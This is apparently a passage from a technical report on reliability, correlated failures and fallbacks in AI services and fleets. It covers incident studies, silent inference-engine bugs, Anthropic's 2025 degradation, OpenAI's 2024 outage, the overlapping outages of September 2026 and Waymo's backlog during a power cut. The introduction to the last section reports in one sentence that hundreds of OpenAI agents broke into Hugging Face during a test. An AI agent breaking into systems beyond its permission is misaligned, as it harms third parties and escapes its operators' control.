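In the failover experiments, researchers killed a replica and a backup took over within seconds or minutes. In one of Microsoft's language-model services, the median severe incident in spring 2025 lasted six to eight hours. Collections of such incidents show what broke and who noticed, but they contain much less information about how many replicas failed together.

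### 156 severe incidents at Microsoft

The most detailed collection is by Ranganathan and colleagues, who analysed 129 incidents of severity 2 and 27 of severity 2.5 from April to June 2025. Microsoft's scale runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. The 2.5 label is for incidents with as much impact as severity 2 that engineers resolved during business hours. The paper doesn't mention any incidents of severity 0 or 1, so it's unclear whether there were none or the study left them out. This matters because an incident that took down most of the fleet would probably be rated 0 or 1.

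Two people first used a draft rulebook to label about a fifth of the incidents by cause, and revised the rules where they disagreed. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. If an incident had several causes, they used the one that appeared first in its summary. To check the labels, the team relabelled 31 randomly chosen incidents, and about 90% of the labels matched. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.

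| Cause | Incidents | Most common forms within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 (60%) | Timeouts (40%), exhausted resources (29%), crashes (12%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong deployment templates (26%), bad machines (19%) |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or wrong headers (81%), invalid outputs (19%) |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Problems during rollouts (33%) |

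Timeouts and exhausted resources in the engine account for about 65 incidents, more than 40% of the total. They came mostly from long requests and heavy load. Since replicas usually carry similar loads, several probably ran short of resources at the same time, but the paper doesn't give the number.

The small operations category understates the risk from releases. A wrong deployment template counts as an infrastructure failure and a wrong header (data that accompanies a request) as a configuration failure, although a release can introduce either. Wrong templates, wrong headers and rollout problems together account for about 30 incidents, or 19%. A staged rollout might have confined many of these incidents to a small part of the fleet.

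An earlier Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), covered June 2020 to February 2024 and used different categories. It attributed 27.2% of severe incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customers' use of the service and 12.7% to operators' errors. It had no category for the inference engine, so the two sets of percentages don't show whether the causes changed over time.

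Outside Microsoft, *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source models. It also traced the main problems to the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. This doesn't show that models rarely make mistakes, because people may be less likely to report those mistakes as failures.

### Alarms and repair times

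*An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, is a follow-up on the same 156 incidents. It groups them by the action that ended the incident and shows how many in each group monitoring caught before customers did.

| Action | Incidents | Caught by monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None, engineers only watched | 75 | 61 (81%) |
| Hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings | 44 | 29 (66%) |
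| More capacity | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Restart | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Rerouting traffic | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 0 |

More than half of the incidents that monitoring caught needed no intervention. Monitoring caught 54 of the 81 incidents that did need it (67%), slightly below the overall rate of 74%.

The follow-up also gives the time from the onset of the fault to its mitigation.

| Month in 2025 | Median | 75th percentile |
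|---|---|---|
| April | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| May | 7 hours | 49 hours |
| June | 6 hours | 12 hours |

These times include the detection delay and everything that happened after the alarm. The original paper defines the time from onset to detection separately and reports that it fell, but gives no values. An incident of seven hours could therefore have gone unnoticed for six hours and taken one hour to fix, or the other way round. The operator would need better monitors in the first case and a faster fallback in the second.

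The times may also overstate how long users had problems. In the 75 incidents that needed no intervention, an engineer still had to confirm that the service had recovered, and the follow-up lists these checks among the reasons for long mitigation times.

Chen and colleagues found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported, compared with 3.8% in the other services. This may be partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The 26% that monitoring missed in 2025 does not necessarily show an improvement, because the earlier 38.3% covers incidents of every severity. They also report that AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as others, but do not disclose the unit of time.

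One of the monitors they describe raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. With steady traffic, a jump in the failure rate from 2% to 20% would trigger it after about seven minutes, and a jump to 8% after 20 minutes. A rise to 3% would never trigger it. Wrong answers wouldn't trigger it either, however many there were, because it counts only failed calls.

### How often operators rerouted traffic

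Rerouting ended seven of the 156 incidents, or 4.5%. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it ended 2.7% of severe incidents. Six of the seven reroutings in 2025 followed engine failures and one followed an infrastructure failure. Rerouting ended none of the 25 configuration failures, and 13 of them needed a hotfix. That fits the idea that rerouting to healthy machines doesn't help if they have the same wrong settings, but with only seven reroutings, the pattern could easily be chance.

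These percentages don't measure how well failover works. When a load balancer immediately moves requests away from a crashed replica, users hardly notice and nobody opens a severe incident, so the most successful failovers are missing from the data. Many unsuccessful failovers are missing too, because Ranganathan and colleagues recorded only the first action that worked.

Rerouting and restarts were partly automated, but together they ended only 21 incidents, or 13%. Engineers made the hotfixes and capacity increases by hand. Backups that start in six seconds would therefore save little time in incidents where a person first has to find the cause and choose a response.

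Rollback, which returns a service to an earlier release or configuration, ended 15.2% of the severe incidents in the earlier Microsoft study. It can help when a new release causes failures across replicas, unlike rerouting to another replica with the same release.

The gateway that reroutes requests can also cause an outage. Pandey and Singh describe a public bug report about LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to several model providers. The gateway counted requests in progress to enforce a limit, but some provider errors left the count too high. After enough of these errors, the gateway rejected every new request, even if the provider had recovered, so every replica behind that limit was unreachable despite being healthy.

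### How an engine bug reaches every replica

Many operators run their models on open-source inference engines, so one bug can affect fleets at many companies. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied silent errors in two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang. They searched the projects' public bug reports for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", then read the results to remove irrelevant ones. This left 90 silent errors, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. They analysed the 70 that developers had closed.

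The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was lower accuracy on standard tests while the text still looked normal. Other bugs produced nonsense, gave different results for the same input or broke the format of tool calls. The root causes were spread across the software:

- 30.6% were in the engine's general logic.
- 25.5% were in the code or settings for a particular model.
- 24.5% were in kernels, the low-level programs that run on the GPU.
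- 19.4% came from rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic.

These shares don't correspond to whole numbers out of 70, so some bugs probably have more than one label.

One bug in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a common-sense test by nearly 30% without producing an error message. Some of Gemma 3's layers use only a limited window of recent text, but vLLM applied that limit to every layer. In one example, the model calculated the cost of a $29 food order as $100. Developers misdiagnosed the problem for months.

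Such a bug affects every replica that runs the affected version and configuration, starting with its first request, because they all perform the same faulty calculation. The replicas still answer health probes, so the load balancer keeps sending them traffic. Comparing two of them doesn't help because both make the same mistake, and the beta factor for this fault is close to 1 within the affected group.

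Which replicas fail together depends on more than their software version. Of the 17 bugs that Gu and colleagues used to test their diagnosis tool, seven involved splitting a model across several GPUs or storing its numbers in a compressed format. One garbled the output of the small model Qwen3.5-4B when it was split across two GPUs. An operator who tested the release on one GPU and then served customers on two would have missed this bug in testing. To catch such bugs, the first stage of a rollout has to use the same models, hardware and settings as the rest of the fleet.

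A backup can sometimes use the same engine with a different model. A bug in the code for Gemma doesn't affect a Llama model on the same release, though a bug in the general logic could affect both. Changing the engine may not help either. SGLang had its own bug with Gemma 3's window, which it set to the wrong size, causing the model to produce garbage. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, separate teams made mistakes in the same difficult part of the task.

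The diagnosis tool EKKA runs the same prompts through the engine and a trusted reference version and looks for the first component where their results diverge. It identified the faulty component on the first attempt in 80% of trials, at about $30 per bug. This could shorten the repair, but someone has to notice the bad answers first. Operators could also catch some of these bugs by comparing answers with a reference version before each release.

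Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 90 bugs, because the number of replicas that ran the affected versions is unknown and the study doesn't report how long each bug was active before someone noticed it.

### Estimates of the share of silent failures

The collections give very different answers to how many failures are silent.

| Collection | Failures with invalid output or no alarm | What the collection contains |
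|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | About 3% | Severe incidents in one service |
| Chen and colleagues | 14.5% | Severe incidents in many AI services |
| Bajaj | 53% | 36 publicly documented failures |

The lowest figure corresponds to about five incidents with invalid outputs. Even those were not completely silent, since the study assigns an HTTP error code to each of its 156 incidents. In one case, malformed speech output made another program fail with visible errors. The study was unlikely to include a fault that only made answers worse.

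The 14.5% in the earlier Microsoft study consists of poor answers (10.7%) and faulty content filters (3.8%). The service returned these results without reporting an error, so user complaints probably revealed many of the incidents.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports the highest figure. It classifies 50 failures by how they came to light, but 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns, so only the 36 public cases count as evidence. These cases come from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, which are more likely to cover failures that went unnoticed until they did harm. Some have little to do with replicas, such as a lawyer's brief with invented citations and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

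Bajaj gives most detection times as broad ranges, such as "weeks to months" for silent failures. Bajaj reports that developers took about 168 hours to report a change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023. This is exactly a week, so it is probably a rough estimate.

Pandey and Singh's five cases include two silent ones, but two of the five come from the researchers' own stress tests, not from production.

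### What incident records leave out

Of the 156 incidents, 150 affected only one endpoint, the address through which applications reach a model. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign that the service contained failures well. But many replicas can serve one endpoint, and the paper doesn't say how many failed.

The paper reports only that the other six incidents each affected more than one endpoint, so a beta factor can't be calculated from them, even for endpoints. If each affected two endpoints, 12 of the 162 endpoint failures were shared, or 7%. If each affected ten, the share was 60 of 210, or 29%.

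A beta factor estimated only from severe incidents would also be too high. Suppose a group of ten replicas has 100 failures of single replicas in a year and two faults that disable all ten. The two shared faults account for 20 of the 120 replica failures, so the beta factor is about 17%. If the incident database contains only those two faults, every recorded failure is shared and the beta factor appears to be 100%.

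Public records often omit when the fault began, too. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri et al., 2025) analyzes about 540 incident reports from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. It measures each incident from the moment the provider said it was investigating, but about 30% of the reports don't include that step. Only 6% have a postmortem. During a ChatGPT outage in April 2024, user complaints began to rise at around 17:30, but OpenAI's timeline starts at 17:56. The official duration of three hours therefore leaves out about 26 minutes, roughly the detection delay.

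Chu and colleagues also checked which services failed together, and found that OpenAI was better than Anthropic at keeping failures in one service from spreading to others. This is one of the few comparisons of joint failures in production, but it treats a whole product such as ChatGPT as one unit.

User complaints provide newer data. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the analytics company Ookla counted days on which US reports of problems with an AI app exceeded ten times that app's median. Across four apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may reflect more users, particularly if Ookla used one median for the whole period. The counts also don't show what failed or when the faults began.

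To estimate the quantities in a fallback plan, an operator would need to record the following:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Number of replicas running, and which ones failed in each event | Beta factor |
| Failures of single replicas, including those users never noticed | Beta factor |
| Release, model, settings, hardware and location of each replica | Failure domains |
| Onset of the fault, and how engineers determined it | Detection delay, time to harm |
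| Time and source of the first alarm | Detection delay, lead time |
| Time of the first harm | Time to harm, lead time |
| Time when the fallback took effect | Switching time |

Operators may already have some of this data in other logs. For example, the NVIDIA team that built the shadow engines counted thousands of restarts, most of which would never appear in a database of severe incidents. If a restart log also recorded each restart's cause and release, an operator could group restarts by cause and estimate a beta factor for crashes.

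Silent failures take more work to study because they cause no restarts that can be counted. For a bad release, the rollout log records when each replica received it, which is the earliest the failure could have begun there. For other faults, the operator could save a random sample of requests and answers, then check it after an incident to find when the share of wrong answers began to rise.

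## Reports on single outages and degradations of AI services

Company post-mortems sometimes include the onset times that incident collections lack. In December 2024, OpenAI published a timeline of an outage that affected all its services. In September 2025, Anthropic explained how three bugs had made its Claude models' answers worse for several weeks. The companies have said much less about the morning of 3 September 2026, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within 90 minutes of one another.

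### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

The first bug began on 5 August 2025, when some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with room for a million tokens of text. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to the load balancer sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with follow-up questions. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

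The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed to the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug was harder to find. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. By 11 August 2025, they had traced the problem to steps of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most probable. Later that month they deployed a fix and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. This bug made a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely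 wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
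| Share of requests | 0.8%, later up to 16% | Not published | Not published |
| Fix or rollback | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |
| Time until then | 30 days | 8 days | 9–10 days, 17–18 for Opus 3 |

The first bug lasted at least 30 days. Anthropic began to deploy the routing fix on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of the company's own platform until 16 September. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), nevertheless gives 4 September as the end of the problem.

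### Why the complaints did not lead to the cause

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic runs benchmarks before a release, has engineers spot-check the answers, and deploys to a small group first, but these safeguards all missed the bugs. The benchmarks were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an error partway through a task might not change the final score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which were often the ones they needed to reproduce a bug.

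The overlap made the bugs harder to diagnose. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change to the load balancer, which had seemed routine.

A small share of misrouted requests is hard to detect from the overall failure rate, as a rough calculation shows. If an ordinary server gives a bad answer to 2% of requests and a wrong server does so for 20%, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate only from 2% to 2.14%. A CUSUM monitor with one false alarm per million checked requests would need to check about 270,000 requests to detect that rise, or about 900 if 16% were misrouted. If it checked only the short requests that reached the long-context servers, 46 would be enough at any time from 5 August on. Anthropic now plans to run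 quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These would be much better at detecting this kind of fault if they kept separate scores for each group of servers.

Users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, like Anthropic's users, noticed a problem before the company's metrics showed it. In autumn 2025, OpenAI investigated growing complaints about Codex without any immediate evidence in its own usage data, according to the company's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025).

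### What a backup could have done for Claude users

The best backup was the same model from another provider. The corrupted output and the compiler bug did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own API, and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The model weights were unaffected, so running them on separately managed servers removed most of the shared causes of failure.

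Another Claude model on Anthropic's own API would have been a poor fallback, because Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Haiku 3.5 were all exposed to at least one of the bugs between 26 and 28 August. Another region wouldn't have helped either if its servers had the same settings and code.

But customers would first have needed a reason to switch, and the status notice describing the first bugs appeared only on 9 September, after Anthropic had begun to fix them. A customer could have caught some of the corrupted output with a few lines of code that check English answers for Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Misrouted requests had no such sign, so to detect them customers would have had to keep scoring a sample of answers themselves.

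### A monitoring tool takes down OpenAI

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage of 11 December 2024 to a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements from the company's machines, which OpenAI introduced to improve reliability. OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters of machines around the world with Kubernetes, a system that starts programs and connects them. In each cluster, a control plane does this administrative work, and a data plane runs the models and answers users.

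The new service made every machine send demanding requests to the control plane. The work required by each request grew with the size of the cluster, so the total load grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. The control plane collapsed in most of the large clusters. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem. It had also checked how much processor time and memory the service used in every cluster, but not how much work it created for the control plane.

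The models could keep running for a while without the control plane, but the programs around them needed DNS to find one another, and DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine kept a temporary copy, or cache, of the addresses it had looked up. These copies expired over about 20 minutes, and most services still worked until then.

| Time (PST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | The change starts to reach the clusters |
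| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | First customers notice problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 p.m. | The rollout reaches the last cluster |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers start moving traffic away from damaged clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | Damage peaks |
| 4:36 p.m. | First cluster recovers |
| 5:36–5:45 p.m. | The API and ChatGPT have largely recovered |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered |

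The cached addresses kept the services healthy for a time after the control planes failed. This delayed the harm, but it also hid the fault from the rollout process, which monitored the health of the services. If the rollout moved at an even pace over its 29 minutes and the first cluster's control plane failed at once, about two thirds of the clusters would already have received the change by 3:11, when the last cached addresses in the first cluster expired. Pausing for half an hour after the first few clusters would have exposed the fault, provided that one of them was large. Monitoring the control plane's load would have exposed it before the cache expired. OpenAI has promised more careful staging and this kind of monitoring.

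The onset is uncertain. OpenAI's timeline shows the change reaching clusters from 2:51, but elsewhere in the same document the company says it deployed the service at 3:12. Detection therefore took either 22 minutes or 1 minute.

The alarm came three minutes before the first harm, and the engineers soon knew what to remove. But they needed the control plane to remove it, and the overload had locked them out. They tried three things in parallel:

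- They shrank the clusters to reduce the number of requests.
- They blocked network access to the control plane so that no new requests could arrive.
- They gave the control plane more machines.

This eventually let them back in. Some clusters then stayed slow because many services were downloading what they needed to restart at the same time, which caused an overload similar to that in a retry storm, but smaller. OpenAI plans to build an emergency route to the control plane, which could shorten the longest interval in this incident.

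Mauskop (2024), an engineer at the hosting firm Render, argues in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* that a couple of lines of Kubernetes configuration could have made the outage much less severe. He assumes that OpenAI's setup resembles Render's.

Failing over to another region gave little protection, because the rollout reached clusters everywhere within half an hour. Some clusters survived because of their size, and OpenAI moved traffic to healthy clusters where it could. Switching to another OpenAI model would not have helped, since all of the company's services depended on the same clusters. Switching to a different provider would have helped, and customers could have done so without waiting for OpenAI's announcement, because failed requests are easy to count.

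### Three services fail on one morning

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Pacific time, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's cloud records.

| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cause | An "infrastructure issue" | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis | Routing error |
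| First reported trouble (UTC) | 13:23 | 13:30 | 14:43 |
| Fix in place | 16:06 | Not published | 15:17 |
| End of the incident | 16:16 | 17:07 | 16:55 |

The times for Claude come from CircleID and the status updates copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Grok's end time is its start time plus the three hours and 37 minutes reported in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

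Sources give different times for the OpenAI outage. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that a routing error at about 14:43 had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users and that a fix was in place by 15:17. The status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) start at 14:58, report a mitigation at 15:50 and close the incident at 16:55. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second period of errors, which may explain part of the difference. The press reports relied on the spokesperson's statement, and OpenAI has since added a write-up to its incident page.

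OpenAI (2026) reported that a configuration change in July 2026 sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too few machines, overloading them for about 40 minutes until engineers reversed it. The September outage lasted about as long, according to the spokesperson, but routing errors can take many forms, and it may have involved a different fault.

### Was there a common cause?

Nobody has confirmed a shared cause for the outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Cloudflare, which many websites use to deliver their traffic, denied any significant disruption, and the large cloud providers reported none.

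The most plausible link is between Claude and Grok. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The two outages started within seven minutes of each other, and only some Claude models failed, as one would expect if Anthropic lost one of its several compute suppliers.

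But ITPro reports Anthropic's contract covers all the capacity of Colossus 1. If that was still true in September, Grok was running elsewhere, and a single fault would have had to affect both sites, perhaps through their power or network. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED.

The Memphis outage would not explain ChatGPT's routing error. ITPro reports speculation that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. There is also a weak precedent from June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity failed on the same day and Perplexity blamed a surge in requests (Tech Newsday, *AI meltdown*, 2024). However, OpenAI has not said that unusual traffic contributed to ChatGPT's September failure.

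### How often chance alone would do this

Suppose the services fail independently. If service *i* has λᵢ outages a year and each lasts *d*ᵢ years, it is down for a fraction λᵢ*d*ᵢ of the time. All three are down at once when one fails while the other two are already down. Since any of them can be the last to fail, this happens at a yearly rate of about

λ₁λ₂λ₃ × (*d*₁*d*₂ + *d*₁*d*₃ + *d*₂*d*₃).

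Status pages and the companies that copy them list at least eight other incidents at OpenAI and six at Anthropic between July and September 2026. They lasted from 39 minutes, in NoCrash's *OpenAI outage on September 15-16, 2026* (2026), to seven hours, for Claude on 5 August in Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI has roughly 30 incidents a year, averaging about two hours each, and Anthropic roughly 24, averaging about four. For Grok, the example below simply assumes 24 incidents a year of three hours each.

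| Assumptions | All three down at once by chance |
|---|---|
| Only large outages count, six a year per service, two hours each | Once in about 30,000 years |
| The rates above | Once in about 170 years |
| The same, but all outages fall in the busiest quarter of the week | Once in about 11 years |
| Every small disturbance counts, 120 a year per service, three hours each | Once in about 20 months |

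The answers differ by a factor of about 18,000, mostly because the formula multiplies three rates. Doubling every rate makes a triple overlap eight times as frequent, and doubling every duration makes it four times as frequent.

Outage records can be unreliable about both duration and severity. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6442* (2026) lists an August outage as lasting 30 minutes, but its summary gives an impact of more than four hours. Pulsetic also classes ChatGPT's outage on 3 September as minor, while IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* describes it as the platform's largest in over a year by number of user reports. A count of major incidents based on Pulsetic's labels would therefore omit it.

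The third row of the table seems more realistic than the second because operators tend to release changes during working hours, when traffic is also high. People would also have been just as struck by a different trio failing together. Five large services make ten possible trios, and if all had similar rates, some trio would fail together by chance about once in 17 years, even without any clustering.

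Triple overlaps also seem more frequent than the rate in the second row. One occurred in June 2024, and LADbible described downtime at ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini in April 2026, while Grok kept working. Three overlaps in 27 months would be very surprising if the true rate were one in 170 years, or even one in 17 years. But the evidence for the earlier two comes partly from user reports, and people may blame a healthy service when other outages are in the news.

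If one fault did hit both Claude and Grok, it takes much less coincidence to explain why all three services were down at once. Claude and Grok were down together for two hours and 46 minutes. If OpenAI had 30 two-hour outages a year, one would overlap with a period that long by chance about once in 60 times. With 120 three-hour outages a year, this would happen about once in 13 times. The calculation can't establish that Claude and Grok shared a cause, but it shows that ChatGPT's failure could have been unrelated.

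### What customers could have switched to

Xinhua reports that Grok's US East and US West APIs were both down, so a second region would not have helped its users. A second region does help against some other faults. On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at a supplier cut off traffic to and from one of OpenAI's regions, and the disruption lasted nearly seven hours (OpenAI, 2026). A customer or operator who could move requests to another region would have had a working backup.

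Switching models worked better for Claude users. Anthropic's list of affected models included the largest ones but not the smaller Sonnet 5, which WIRED says had only brief trouble shortly after 16:00. Sonnet 5 would therefore have been a sensible fallback for about two and a half hours, for tasks it could do. In August 2025, by contrast, bugs affected several Claude models at once.

Using several providers can protect against such a morning, but having contracts with them isn't enough. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies and still had an outage, which it blamed on Grok and Claude. A person who moved from Claude to ChatGPT at 13:30 would have had a little over an hour before ChatGPT failed too. By the spokesperson's account, all three services had problems at the same time for only 34 minutes, so someone free to switch among them could have avoided most of the three-hour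 outages. Companies able to switch to OpenAI's API may have avoided even more, because OpenAI's notice named ChatGPT and Codex but not the API.

### The intervals compared

| Incident | Onset to first harm | Onset to alarm | Alarm to fix or switch | Onset to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests, 2025 | None | 3–4 weeks | About a week | 30–42 days |
| Claude, corrupted output, 2025 | None | At most 8 days | Not published | 8 days |
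| Claude, compiler bug, 2025 | None | At most 10 days | Not published | 9–18 days |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 25 minutes (or 4) | 22 minutes (or 1) | 14 minutes until traffic began to move | 4 hours 47 minutes (or 4 hours 26) |
| Claude, 3 September 2026 | Not published | Not published | 2 hours 43 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| Grok, 3 September 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | 3 hours 37 minutes |
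| ChatGPT, 3 September 2026 | Not published | At most 15 minutes | At least 19 minutes | 34 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes |

For the misrouted requests, the alarm time is when Anthropic began investigating in late August. The bracketed times for OpenAI apply if the fault began at 3:12. For Claude on 3 September, the status page gives only the time of the first reported trouble, so the intervals start then. For ChatGPT, the alarm time is when the public notice appeared, though engineers may have known earlier.

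In the 2025 degradation, finding the problem took far longer than fixing it. If Anthropic had recognised the misrouting after a day and still taken a week to fix it, the bug would have lasted eight days instead of 30 and ended before the load-balancing change made it much worse. A faster rollback would have saved only a few days.

Faster detection might not have helped in the December 2024 outage. Even with an instant alarm at 2:51, engineers would have been locked out if the control planes had already failed. The lead time before the first harm was three minutes, but engineers took 14 minutes to begin moving traffic, which was too late for the first customers affected. Another 13 minutes remained before the damage peaked, but there were too few healthy clusters to take all the traffic.

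Much of a short outage can pass before customers see a public notice. ChatGPT's notice appeared 15 minutes after the routing error began, in an outage that the spokesperson said lasted 34 minutes. Software that switched to another working provider after one minute of failed requests would have avoided 14 of those 15 minutes.

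## Reports on fleets that act in the world

When a chatbot fails, its users can wait or try another provider, but a driverless taxi that stops still takes up space on the road, and an AI agent can't undo copying someone's private data. In two cases, harm began while the fleet was still running. Waymo's taxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

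### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights, eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025).

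Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote worker. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, but sent so many confirmation requests within a short time that a backlog built up. Some cars waited longer for an answer and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze during rides, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

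Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. City officials sharply criticised the stalled cars, according to Hoodline (2025). Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the length of the waits and the number of remote workers, so readers can't tell from it how much of the congestion the cars caused.

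### How a fleet runs out of human help

A check that is safe for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose, for example, that 500 cars share ten remote workers, and each check takes half a minute. On a normal day, each car needs a check about once every 50 minutes. On average, five cars need help at any moment, and more than ten need it at once only about 1% of the time. Ten workers are enough because it is rare for many cars to need help at once.

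Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask for a check after 15 minutes of driving. The fleet would send about 32 requests a minute if nobody had to wait, but the workers can answer only 20. With *N* cars, *m* workers, *s* minutes per check and *d* minutes of driving between requests, each car gets an answer every *N* × *s* / *m* minutes, and it drives for only *d* of them. It therefore stands still for

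*N* × *s* / *m* − *d*

minutes per request. In the example, that is 25 − 15 = 10 minutes. Each car then makes a request every 25 minutes, only twice as often as on a normal day, but each stop lasts 20 times as long, and about 200 of the 500 cars are standing still at any moment.

The formula applies only once the workers are overloaded, at about 310 cars in this example. Below that, most cars still get an answer almost immediately. Above it, each additional car adds three seconds to every stop. This would explain why the same checks worked in smaller outages.

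Cars that block one another make the shortage worse. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. If workers answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that still can't move because another is in front of it. If a third of the answers are wasted this way, the average stop in the example grows from 10 minutes to 22.5.

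An operator can hire more workers or have the cars send fewer requests. In the example, doubling the workers or halving the requests would remove most of the delay. Waymo chose the second option and began sending the whole fleet an update with information about regional outages, so that cars can cross dark signals more decisively. The update reduces the delay, but it probably also removes some of the human checks. If there is a flaw in how the cars handle dark signals, every car shares it, and a person is now less likely to catch it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars handle dark signals well, but Waymo doesn't report how often a worker overruled a car.

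The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that ask a person for approval when unsure. An agent that waits an hour to pay an invoice usually does little harm, but a car that waits ten minutes in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it. Human review is therefore a much better fallback for fleets that can wait without getting in anyone's way.

### Parking a whole fleet

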